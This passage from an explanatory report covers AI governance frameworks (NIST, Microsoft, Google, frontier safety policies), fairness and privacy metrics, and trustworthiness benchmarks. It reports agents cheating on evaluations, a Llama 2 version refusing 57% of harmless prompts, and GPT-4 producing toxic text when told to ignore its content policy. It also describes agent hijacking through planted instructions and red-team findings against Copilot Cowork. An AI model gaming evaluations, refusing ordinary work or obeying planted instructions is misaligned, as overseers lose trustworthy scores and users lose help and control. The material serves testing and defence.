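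- confabulation, or false content stated with confidence;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- data privacy;
- environmental impacts;
- harmful bias, and homogenisation, in which outputs become too alike;
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and emotional attachment;
- information integrity, which includes large-scale disinformation;
- information security, which includes help with cyberattacks;
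- intellectual property;
- obscene, degrading or abusive content;
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems with parts from other suppliers.

NIST lists the risks alphabetically, which is why weapons come first. Naming CBRN weapons is still a real change from the AI RMF's seven characteristics, because NIST described an outcome that would count as catastrophic misuse in a safety agenda and attached specific actions to it.

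Before developing a highly capable model, a company should write a test plan and a response policy, and then check periodically for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and offensive cyber capabilities. It should set minimum thresholds for approving a system's release and have a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable. Other actions concern dangerous information in training data and the finished system's handling of requests for help with making weapons.

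These steps are close to what companies write in frontier safety frameworks, their policies for testing their strongest models for dangerous capabilities. But NIST again gives no thresholds, so the company decides what counts as unacceptable. Loss of control is not one of the twelve risks. NIST limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. (Researchers at Berkeley have written a separate profile that goes further.)

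NIST is also preparing a profile for critical infrastructure, meaning essential systems such as electricity and water. It released a concept note on 7 April 2026, an early step towards guidance on specific practices for operators that use AI. The profile could make "defined conditions" more exact than they are in the general framework. A water utility can state which pressures and chemical levels are dangerous, and its engineers have usually done so long before considering AI.

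### A revision in progress

NIST has always described the AI RMF as a living document, but the current revision began with a political instruction. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work. The agency's website describes the new version as in progress, and no revised text appears to have been published by early December 2026.

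It is therefore too early to know what will happen to "fair, with harmful bias managed", but the existing text suggests which passages are at risk. One category of Govern prioritizes "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", which matches the instruction almost word for word. Two subcategories, one under Govern and one under Map, call for demographic diversity among the people who assess risks. Deleting all three would change who examines the loan model but leave the fairness test in Measure 2 intact.

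The definition of fairness is more vulnerable to revision because it refers to "equality and equity". NIST could delete one word and keep the characteristic, or treat the whole passage as part of what the White House wants removed. Neither the seven definitions nor Measure 2 mentions misinformation or climate change, so those parts of the instruction may matter more for the Generative AI Profile, if NIST revises that too. Lenders remain subject to discrimination law whatever NIST decides.

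By contrast, 18 civil society groups asked NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement in a separate document, its draft guidance on automated tests of language models, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation and one of the groups. They also wanted tests designed for particular areas, including housing and lending.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued another order, directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the new term for now covers exactly what the existing statutory definition of AI covers. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations and contracts. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress.

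In this usage, the bank's loan model is super intelligence. Researchers generally use the term for a system far more capable than people, and the HLEG's footnote on long-term concerns used it for something many experts thought unrealistic. A federal document with "super intelligence" in its title therefore may or may not concern highly capable AI. NIST has not yet finished changing its terms. The office responsible for the framework is now the "SI Program", but NIST's contact details for it still include an "AI RMF Team".

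### NIST's testing centre

A separate part of NIST tests the most capable models. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which released the second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) in January 2025. "Dual-use" means the same general model can serve harmless and harmful purposes. According to June 2025 slides by NIST (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). After the September 2026 order, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

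The centre's purpose changed when it dropped "safety" from its name, but it kept much of its work on catastrophic misuse. NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its duties include assessing foreign systems, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and securing US dominance in international standards. It also evaluates capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

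NIST's March 2026 slides describe agreements with frontier companies that gave the centre access to models before and after release. The companies waived their terms of service so that testers could try to get round the models' safeguards. The centre also chaired a task force on national security risks, with members from the energy, defence and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

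One of the centre's tests covers agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. It built a copy of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files. It then used an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the most successful attacks, to measure how much effort it takes to hijack different models. Its staff argue that ordinary security tests often overestimate how well models resist an attacker who adapts. They have also studied agents that cheat on evaluations. If an agent can cheat, a good score may be weak evidence of the ability or safeguard that the test was meant to measure.

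Some of the newest guidance comes closer to addressing loss of control. In October 2026, NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA, working with the National Security Agency, released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate highly capable agents. gHale (2026) reports in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices are meant especially for agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision, before release or with reduced safeguards.

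On 24 November 2026 the centre published a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and invited comments until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the difference AI makes to what people can do. In research on catastrophic misuse, it means how much more easily someone could cause harm with a model's help than with a search engine and textbooks alone. The most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial in which one group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it without, and researchers compare the results. For biological weapons, researchers have to use harmless stand-in tasks, and they often keep details of the method secret, which makes the results hard for others to check.

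In a March 2026 announcement, NIST (2026) also used the word for a benefit, gains in workforce productivity. The same kind of trial can measure both harm and productivity, but a low result would be reassuring only when the trial measures a biosecurity risk.

### Evidence on whether the framework reduces harm

In a short section of *AI RMF 1.0* on effectiveness, NIST encouraged users to review whether the framework had helped them and left ways of measuring its effects to future work. Three years later, that work was still at an early stage. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards*, which NIST published, proposes a way to evaluate standards but does not measure the AI RMF's effects. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, NIST asked for public feedback on the proposal, and Lane hoped readers would identify where standards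 are most needed.

None of this is evidence either way on whether organisations using the AI RMF cause less harm. A convincing study would be difficult to run. Banks that adopt a voluntary framework are probably more careful to begin with, so a simple comparison with other banks would overstate the framework's benefit. Adopters also look harder for problems and may report more of them. Because each organisation can select different parts of the framework, researchers would first have to establish what "using" it meant in each case.

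A bank could start with a smaller test on its own records, comparing the impacts it predicted in Map with the complaints and errors that followed, and checking how often a bad result in Measure led to a change in Manage. This would show whether the documented assessments changed any decisions, though not how the bank would have fared without the framework.

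## How companies run responsible-AI programmes

Large technology companies have turned trustworthy-AI frameworks into rules for their own product teams. Microsoft organises its programme around NIST's four functions, and Google uses the same functions to report on its own. A company can go further than NIST because it can order its employees to follow its rules and hold back products that fail to meet them. It is hard to find out how often companies hold products back.

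### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft has six AI principles: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. Since 2019 it has had a Responsible AI Standard, which sets out how teams should apply them. The public version (Microsoft, 2022) turns the six principles into 17 goals, most of which have a list of numbered requirements.

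If Microsoft built the bank's loan model, one of the Standard's fairness goals would apply, because it covers systems that affect who gets finance, housing, jobs or healthcare. The team would have to identify the groups at risk, including people who belong to more than one, and set in advance the largest acceptable difference between their approval rates. If the actual difference was larger, the team would have to reconsider the model's data and design, then tell customers about any remaining gap. Unlike NIST, Microsoft therefore requires a target as well as a documented result, although the team chooses the target. The Standard acknowledges that "it is seldom clear how to make such trade-offs" and advises the team to consult its attorney.

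Every team also completes an impact assessment, usually while defining the product, and reviewers must approve it before development starts. In Microsoft's template, teams list the potential benefits and harms to each stakeholder. The team updates the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

The assessment also shows whether the product is a Restricted Use, which the company limits or forbids, or a Sensitive Use, which goes to a central team, the Office of Responsible AI. A use is sensitive if it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The loan model meets the first criterion.

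Under the 2022 text, a system that misses its release criteria is not automatically stopped. For several goals, the team and its reviewers write a plan for managing the gap until they can close it. If the system is unreliable, the team has to reconsider what the system is for. For some Sensitive Uses, the Office of Responsible AI reviews the results and decides how to proceed.

Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard with help from more than 80 employees across over 30 teams, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). One chapter now covers AI that Microsoft develops, and another covers third-party applications it deploys. Core requirements apply to every model, platform or application, and extra ones apply in particular scenarios, such as frontier models, agents, or chatbots that people may become emotionally attached to. The company explains that older methods assessed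 a single model with a defined use, an approach that suits a loan model fairly well but not an agent that combines several models and tools.

### One product from review to release

Copilot Cowork is an agent of this kind. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and Cowork carries it out in the user's Microsoft 365 account, for example by sending emails with attachments or rearranging a calendar. It went to Sensitive Use review because of these agentic capabilities. (It isn't obvious which of the three criteria an email assistant meets, so Microsoft seems to read them broadly.)

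The reviewers worked with the company's red team, whose members attack products to find weaknesses, and identified three main risks. The first was that users might persuade Cowork to ignore its safeguards, or an outsider might hijack it with planted instructions. The second was that it might produce harmful content, and the third was that it might do the task wrong.

The product team then tested Cowork for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork has to get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions gave permission. It can't reach data that the user can't reach. It refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance, and it flags text that looks like a planted instruction. Microsoft writes that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but gives no figures or point of comparison.

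Microsoft released Cowork, part of its Copilot family of assistants, to early-access customers in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. It published a document on Cowork's intended uses and limitations, and it continues to monitor its products after release, though this monitoring has had gaps. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's audit log. Microsoft had recorded the activity elsewhere. It searched more than 90 million log entries, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it.

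### What the reviews change

Microsoft's figures for July 2025 to June 2026 suggest a busy programme:

- It handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, out of just over 1,900 since 2019.
- More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar autonomy.
- Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. About a tenth of those were in financial services, which works out at a dozen or so cases like the bank's.
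- Teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for a separate review before release.
- In the calendar year 2025, the company's security centre received over 11,000 reports of possible problems and escalated more than 600 to full AI safety or security cases.

These figures measure activity, but Microsoft doesn't say in its chapters on development and deployment how many of the 450 cases ended in a refusal, a delay or a substantial redesign. Readers therefore can't tell whether the review is strict or approves nearly everything. Even a low refusal rate wouldn't prove the review lenient, since teams may drop hopeless ideas before submitting them.

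Research inside companies has been less encouraging than their own reports. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed people whose job was to bring AI ethics into products. They described workplaces in which policies, daily practice and results were poorly connected. Companies put launch dates ahead of ethics, which was hard to express in the metrics they used to judge success. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that the work relied on. Staff who raised a problem often did so at personal risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group. The study was qualitative, so it explains how such efforts fail but not how often, and it predates most of the current procedures.

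A compulsory review before launch should help with the first problem, because the product team can't skip it. Microsoft's case studies offer some newer evidence that reviews and tests change products. While testing an image generator, MAI-Image-1, a team noticed that it might draw children when nobody had asked for them, for instance when given the prompt "people jumping on a trampoline". The team tightened the filter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. Another team designed Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, to ask for missing details, because a user with a sore calf may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight.

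Microsoft chose these examples, though, and all of the products reached the public. They show that safety work can change a product the company wants to release, but not that it can stop one. Microsoft does say that some releases can be stopped. The teams behind the support agent on its website halt deployment if automated test results fall below a set standard, and third-party applications in a restricted category cannot go ahead.

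### What Google withdrew

Employees with no formal role in ethics influenced Google's AI policy in 2018. The company had developed AI for the US military's Project Maven, which analysed drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April, and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). In June, Google published AI principles that it called "concrete standards". They listed seven objectives, including avoiding unfair bias and building in privacy, and four kinds of application that the company would not design or deploy.

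In February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives in its AI Principles with three broad aims (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and removed the list of four kinds of AI application it had said it would not pursue.

| What Google ruled out in 2018 | What remained after February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed a material risk | The weighing of benefits against risks, without the ban |
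| Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people | Nothing specific |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing specific |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | A promise of oversight to keep the work in line with those principles |

Google's 2018 promise not to pursue AI likely to cause overall harm was always weak, because it made an exception where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The losses that matter are the promises on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms. An employee could have checked a particular contract against those two promises. The new wording requires "appropriate human oversight", as quoted in the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), and almost any contract is compatible with that. The 2018 text did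 not rule out all military work. Google said then that it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the company's reasons in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and international bodies had published common principles, so Google no longer had to rely on its own. They also argued that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security, among other aims.

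The last reason could justify dropping the ban on weapons, but it is hard to see how any of the reasons justifies dropping the ban on surveillance that violates international norms. The post mentions neither weapons nor surveillance. It also announced that Google had made its policy stricter in another area, by updating its frontier safety framework to address the risk of a system deliberately undermining human control.

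### Toolkits and certificates

IBM has published free software for much of the technical side of such a programme. AI Fairness 360 (2018) compares a model's results across groups and includes methods for narrowing the gaps. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (2018) runs attacks on a model, such as altering its inputs or trying to extract its training data, and includes defences. AI Explainability 360 (2019) produces explanations for different audiences. In 2020 IBM handed all three to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Microsoft has similar tools, Fairlearn and InterpretML, which its 2022 Standard recommends but does not require.

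The bank's data team could run all of IBM's toolkits on the loan model within a few days. The results would show the size of the gap between men and women under a dozen or more definitions of fairness, but not which definition to use, how large a gap to tolerate, or who has the authority to withdraw the model.

The international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023. It works much like their older standard for information security. An organisation defines which of its activities the system covers, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects what it finds. An outside auditor can then certify that the organisation meets the standard. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says that the company has products certified to it.

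A certificate is better evidence than ALTAI's self-assessment because an outside auditor has checked the company's work. But the auditor certifies the management system, not the fairness of any one model. The bank could hold the certificate despite a gap between men's and women's approval rates, provided it had followed its own procedures for dealing with the gap.

### The second process for frontier models

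Several of these companies also run a second process, under a frontier safety framework. Microsoft's framework dates from February 2025 and grew out of commitments that it and fifteen other AI companies made in May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul. The table compares Microsoft's framework with the Responsible AI Standard.

| | Responsible AI Standard | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
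| What triggers it | Any AI that Microsoft develops, or a third-party application it deploys; Sensitive Uses get further review | A model that frontier AI laws cover, or heavy fine-tuning with over a third of the base model's computing power |
| Which risks it covers | Unfairness, unreliability, loss of privacy, over-reliance, misuse of a product and others | Weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control, large-scale manipulation |
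| Who decides | The product's reviewers, and the Office of Responsible AI for Sensitive Uses | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Whether it can stop a release | Yes for some restricted uses; otherwise a missed criterion can lead to a plan or a decision | Yes, if the company can't reduce the risk to "medium" or lower |

Microsoft's process for frontier models starts with general tests of reasoning, software engineering and similar abilities, which it repeats during development and at least every six months. A model that does very well goes on to a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out its full abilities and rate each dangerous one as low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, a model reaches "high" if, for example, it gives someone with a general scientific education meaningful help in developing a known biological threat. A model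 rated "high" needs safeguards and a new assessment. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate.

Microsoft added loss of control to its list in February 2026, but without any ratings. The company says it is still researching how to test for it before release and what level of risk to accept. Its promise to pause presumably applies here too, but nobody has defined which result would trigger a pause.

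The two processes also examine different things. Microsoft reviews a product like Cowork because of what it does for users, whichever model it uses. As written, the frontier process would not cover another company's unmodified model, even if Microsoft built an agent on it.

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while other expert reviews cover the applications built on those models. Before releasing Gemini 3, Google tested whether it reached any of a set of dangerous capability levels, gave early access to outsiders including the UK's AI Security Institute, and published its reasons for considering the model safe to deploy.

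### How firm the commitments are

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. The number seems to have changed little in the following months. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, still counted 12 when they revised their study in 2026. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework at the Seoul summit but had not produced one. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, but most companies of that size already had one.

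Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could improve a great deal by borrowing from the others.

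The totals are low partly because the companies are compared with nuclear operators, which have had decades to develop their practices. The scores measure what a company has written down, which may be better or worse than what it does. xAI, for example, committed to sharing test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third, but it published the reasoning behind each score, so readers can check for favouritism.

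Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50%, for a clear commitment to stop development when their safeguards fall short. The other eight companies, including Microsoft, scored 25% or less. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" were common in this part of the companies' policies, and it was often unclear who could veto a release. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most did not mention a senior executive in charge of risk. These gaps resemble what Ali and colleagues heard from ethics staff, that someone may have the job of raising a problem without the authority to delay the launch.

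The scores predate the changes of 2026. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, and aligned its framework with new laws in the EU, California and New York. In February, Anthropic released a third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, cited this decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

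The earlier policy was already less unilateral than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues point out that it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. If several companies reason this way, the least careful of them could set the standard for the rest. The law may also encourage companies to make vaguer commitments, which are harder to violate, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

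## How fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability are measured

Trustworthy-AI frameworks mostly let organisations choose their own measures, and the choice can change the result a lot. In the loan model below, the gap between two groups is either 22 or 7 percentage points, depending on which rates the bank compares.

### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose the bank's model scores 1,000 applicants, 500 each in groups A and B. In group A, 300 would repay a loan, and the model approves 270 of them, plus 40 people who would default. In group B, 200 would repay, and the model approves 160 of them, plus 40 who would default.

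| Rate | How to compute it | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Approved applicants ÷ all applicants | 310/500 = 62% | 200/500 = 40% | 22 points |
| True positive rate | Approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 270/300 = 90% | 160/200 = 80% | 10 points |
| False positive rate | Approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 40/200 = 20% | 40/300 = 13.3% | 6.7 points |
| Precision | Approved repayers ÷ all approved applicants | 270/310 = 87.1% | 160/200 = 80% | 7.1 points |

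A group fairness metric compares the rates of a model's decisions or errors across groups. Three common definitions of fairness each require some of these rates to be equal. In the formulas, P is a probability and the vertical bar means "among".

- Demographic parity requires equal approval rates: P(approved | A) = P(approved | B).
- Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(approved | repays, A) = P(approved | repays, B), and P(approved | defaults, A) = P(approved | defaults, B).
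- Predictive parity requires equal precision: P(repays | approved, A) = P(repays | approved, B).

The model fails all three, but not always to the disadvantage of the same group. It turns down 20% of the repayers in group B and only 10% of those in group A, which looks like discrimination against B. But 20% of its approved borrowers in B default, compared with 12.9% in A, so someone in group A could complain that the bank holds A to a stricter standard. Both complaints have the arithmetic right. (When groups repay at different rates, a model generally can't satisfy every definition at once.)

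Overall accuracy would show very little of this. The model decides correctly for 86% of group A and 84% of group B, counting both approvals and rejections.

Even 1,000 applicants are a fairly small sample. The 10-point gap in true positive rates has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5 to 16.5 points. The interval for the gap in false positive rates just includes zero, so the bank can't rule out from this sample alone that the model treats defaulters in both groups alike.

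The example assumes the bank knows whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, which a real lender never learns. A real lender can calculate approval rates and precision from its own records. To calculate the true and false positive rates, it has to estimate whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, or lend to a random sample of them and accept the losses.

### Robustness to change and to attack

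Cano Córdoba notes that robustness researchers have paid particular attention to two kinds of unexpected condition: shifts in the data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause an error. The bank needs a separate test for each, because a recession shifts the data without targeting the model's weak points, while a dishonest broker looks for them.

To test how the model copes with changed data, the bank keeps it fixed and measures its performance under different conditions. Suppose a recession causes one in ten applicants who would have repaid to default, without changing anything in their application files. The model still approves the same 510 people, but 123 of them now default instead of 80, which raises the default rate among approved borrowers from 15.7% to 24.1%. Accuracy falls only from 85% to 81.4%, so a team that monitored accuracy alone might see a modest decline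 while defaults rose by about half. A real recession would hit some occupations before others, which could widen or narrow the gaps between the groups.

For deliberate attack, the usual measure is adversarial accuracy, the model's worst-case accuracy when an attacker may change each input by up to a fixed limit. If f is the model, x an input, y the correct answer and r the limit, then:

adversarial accuracy = share of cases in which f(x′) = y for every x′ within distance r of x

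In adversarial accuracy, a case counts as correct only if no permitted change would make the model wrong. Say the bank approves scores of 500 and above, and rearranging debts can move a score by up to 10 points. The model's 850 correct decisions include 45 rejections of defaulters with scores of 490 to 499 and 30 approvals of repayers with scores of 500 to 509. An attacker could reverse all 75, which would leave 775 of 1,000 decisions correct, an adversarial accuracy of 77.5%.

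The bank might count only the 45 defaulters, on the grounds that no repayer would try to lower their own score. The figure is then 80.5%. Which figure is better depends on who the attacker is, since a rival or a vandal might well want good customers rejected. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft taxonomy that Hamin (2026) and four co-authors wrote for NIST, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. It also covers poisoned training data and privacy breaches, which adversarial accuracy does not measure.

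The bank can often calculate the worst case exactly for a simple loan model. This is usually impractical for a large neural network, so testers run the attacks they know and count the failures. The accuracy they measure is an upper limit on the true adversarial accuracy, because a better attack might cause more failures.

### Differential privacy and membership inference

Differential privacy expresses its limit on one person's influence as an inequality. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one customer's record. A randomised algorithm M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

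P(M(D) is in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) is in S)

Here exp(ε) is 2.718 raised to the power ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and at ε = 0 the record makes no difference.

For example, the bank can use an old survey trick to estimate how many customers have missed a payment to another lender. Each customer tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who has missed a payment says yes with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so exp(ε) = 3 and ε is about 1.1. Nobody can be sure from an answer whether that customer has missed a payment, but the bank can still estimate the total. If 40% of customers say yes, about 30% have missed a payment.

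Developers can train a model in a similar way, by limiting how much each record can influence each step of training and then adding noise. If an outcome has a 2% chance without a customer's record, then at ε = 1 it has at most a 5.4% chance with the record included. At ε = 10, exp(ε) is about 22,000, so the guarantee allows almost any change in that chance. Privacy losses also accumulate, so two analyses with ε = 0.5 each can have a total ε of up to 1. A company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε therefore tells customers very little about how well their data is protected.

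Membership inference tests a finished model by having an attacker take someone's record and try to work out whether the developer used it in training. Models tend to fit their training records slightly better than new ones, so the attacker guesses that the record was used when the model's prediction for it is correct and unusually confident.

The bank can simulate this attack with 1,000 records it used for training and 1,000 similar ones it held back. Suppose the attack flags 620 of the training records and 480 of the others as training data. It classifies 57% of the 2,000 records correctly, which is not much better than chance. With a stricter threshold, it might flag 40 training records and only 4 others. It would then miss most of the training records, but 40 of the 44 records it flagged would be correct. If the bank reported only the 57%, it would overlook the risk to those 40 customers.

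The stricter result also gives a rough check on a claim of differential privacy. Under ε-differential privacy, the attack can flag members at most exp(ε) times as often as non-members. A tenfold ratio therefore implies ε is at least 2.3, ignoring sampling error, which is large with only four false alarms.

Neither measure would show whether a model can infer an applicant's illness from card payments. Differential privacy only ensures that the model would be about as likely to make this inference without that applicant's record in its training data.

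### What a Shapley value explains

Many explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method explains the model's output afterwards. One widely used kind uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. They take the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output, and divide it among the applicant's features.

Let v(S) be the output one would expect from the model when only the features in the set S are known, and let n be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is:

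φᵢ = sum, over every set S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is a weight, the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the expected output when feature i is added to S. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over every order.

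Consider a version of the loan model with two features, income and debts, and an applicant who earns a lot and owes a lot. The model's estimate that this person will repay is:

- 50% when neither feature is known, the share of all 1,000 applicants who would repay;
- 70% when only income is known;
- 40% when only debts are known;
- 45% when both are known.

Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes after debts, so its Shapley value is the average, 12.5 points. Debts subtract 10 points if they come first and 25 if they come after income, so their value is −17.5. The two values add up to −5, the difference between this applicant's 45% and the average of 50%. Twenty features can form more than a million sets, so software usually relies on sampling or shortcuts.

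An applicant told that debts lowered their score by 17.5 points would not necessarily gain 17.5 points by paying them off, because the figure is an average of two comparisons, and neither is the model's output for the same person without debts. To find out how the score would change, the bank has to run the model again with different debts. The values also depend on the comparison group, so they would change if the bank compared this applicant with approved borrowers only.

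Shapley values don't show whether 45% is a good estimate, or whether income is partly a proxy for membership of group A. They also don't measure how explainable the model is. To measure that, testers can check whether removing the features with the largest values changes the output most, and whether loan officers who see the explanations catch more of the model's mistakes. An explanation that passes the first check could easily fail the second.

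### The first benchmarks for language models

Researchers evaluate language models with benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a scoring rule. They built these because a language model has no fixed list of features and no single decision to check. Some benchmarks cover most of the trustworthy-AI list at once.

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early example, tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight areas: toxicity, stereotypes, three kinds of robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. It also tested how the models behaved when someone tried to mislead them. For toxicity, each model continued each prompt 25 times and failed the prompt if a classifier rated any continuation toxic. GPT-4 failed on 0.3% of harmless prompts with ordinary instructions and on 100% of them when instructed to ignore OpenAI's content policy.

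Their fairness test is the closest to the loan example. They turned rows from a standard dataset into sentences describing a person's age, education, job and other details, and asked the models whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They calculated the gap in approval rates (here, rates of "yes" answers) and the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The loan model scores 0.22 and 0.10 on these measures. GPT-4 scored 0.21 and 0.26 between men and women, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.17 and 0.20.

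Wang and colleagues then put 32 worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4's first gap was 0.10 when high earners were equally common among the men and women in the examples, and 0.28 when only the men were high earners. The gap changed without any retraining, so a language model's fairness score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

DecodingTrust tested privacy by trying to make models reveal email addresses from a public collection of messages from the energy company Enron, which the models had very probably seen in training. Extraction could be 100 times more accurate when the attacker already knew the part of the address after the @ sign. Whether the models kept secrets from a conversation also depended on odd details of wording. They would reveal something told to them "confidentially" but not something told to them "in confidence".

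In *TrustLLM* (2024), Sun, Huang and colleagues reviewed 600 papers and chose eight dimensions of trustworthiness: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets, but only on the first six dimensions, because they found transparency and accountability too difficult to benchmark. They therefore did not measure explainability, which would come under transparency.

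Sun and colleagues found that more capable models were generally more trustworthy, although one version of Llama 2 refused 57% of harmless prompts. GPT-4 was the best at recognising stereotypes, but its accuracy was only 65%. The rate at which models agreed with stereotyped statements ranged from 0.5% to nearly 60%. ChatGPT's judgements of whether a given use of private information was appropriate had a correlation of 0.665 with people's judgements, while the correlation for Oasst-12b, an open model, was slightly negative.

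### Newer benchmarks and the scores of recent models

Any fixed set of test questions becomes less useful over time, partly because it can end up in the training data of later models. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with TrustGen, a platform that keeps generating new test cases. TrustGen covers text models, image generators and models that read images, and adds a category called "advanced AI risk" for the text models. Other benchmarks are more specialised. *TrustLDM* (2026) tests language models that use diffusion, a different way of generating text. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) covers mental health, including whether a model recognises a crisis and escalates it.

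One of the largest recent studies, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), ran 46 tests on more than 120 models. The tests cover nine areas, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), insecure code, invented facts, privacy and bias. OpenAI's GPT-5 came first overall.

Agents need different tests, because an agent can do damage on the way to a perfectly good final answer. *AgentAudit* (2026) gives each agent a composite trust score out of 100, averaged over nine tasks:

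| Model | Score | Main reason for a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 | – |
| GPT-5 | 80.6 | – |
| Sarvam 105B | 57.6 | Complied with unsafe instructions |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | Failed to complete the task |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6 | Made mistakes in using tools |

By this ranking, Sarvam is more trustworthy than Llama or Gemini. A bank worried about fraud might disagree, since an agent that fails to make a payment usually does less harm than one that makes a payment it should have refused. Nine tasks are also a small sample for comparing models. Rankings date quickly too, and the five models here include none of the GPT-6 models that OpenAI had released by autumn 2026.

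### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

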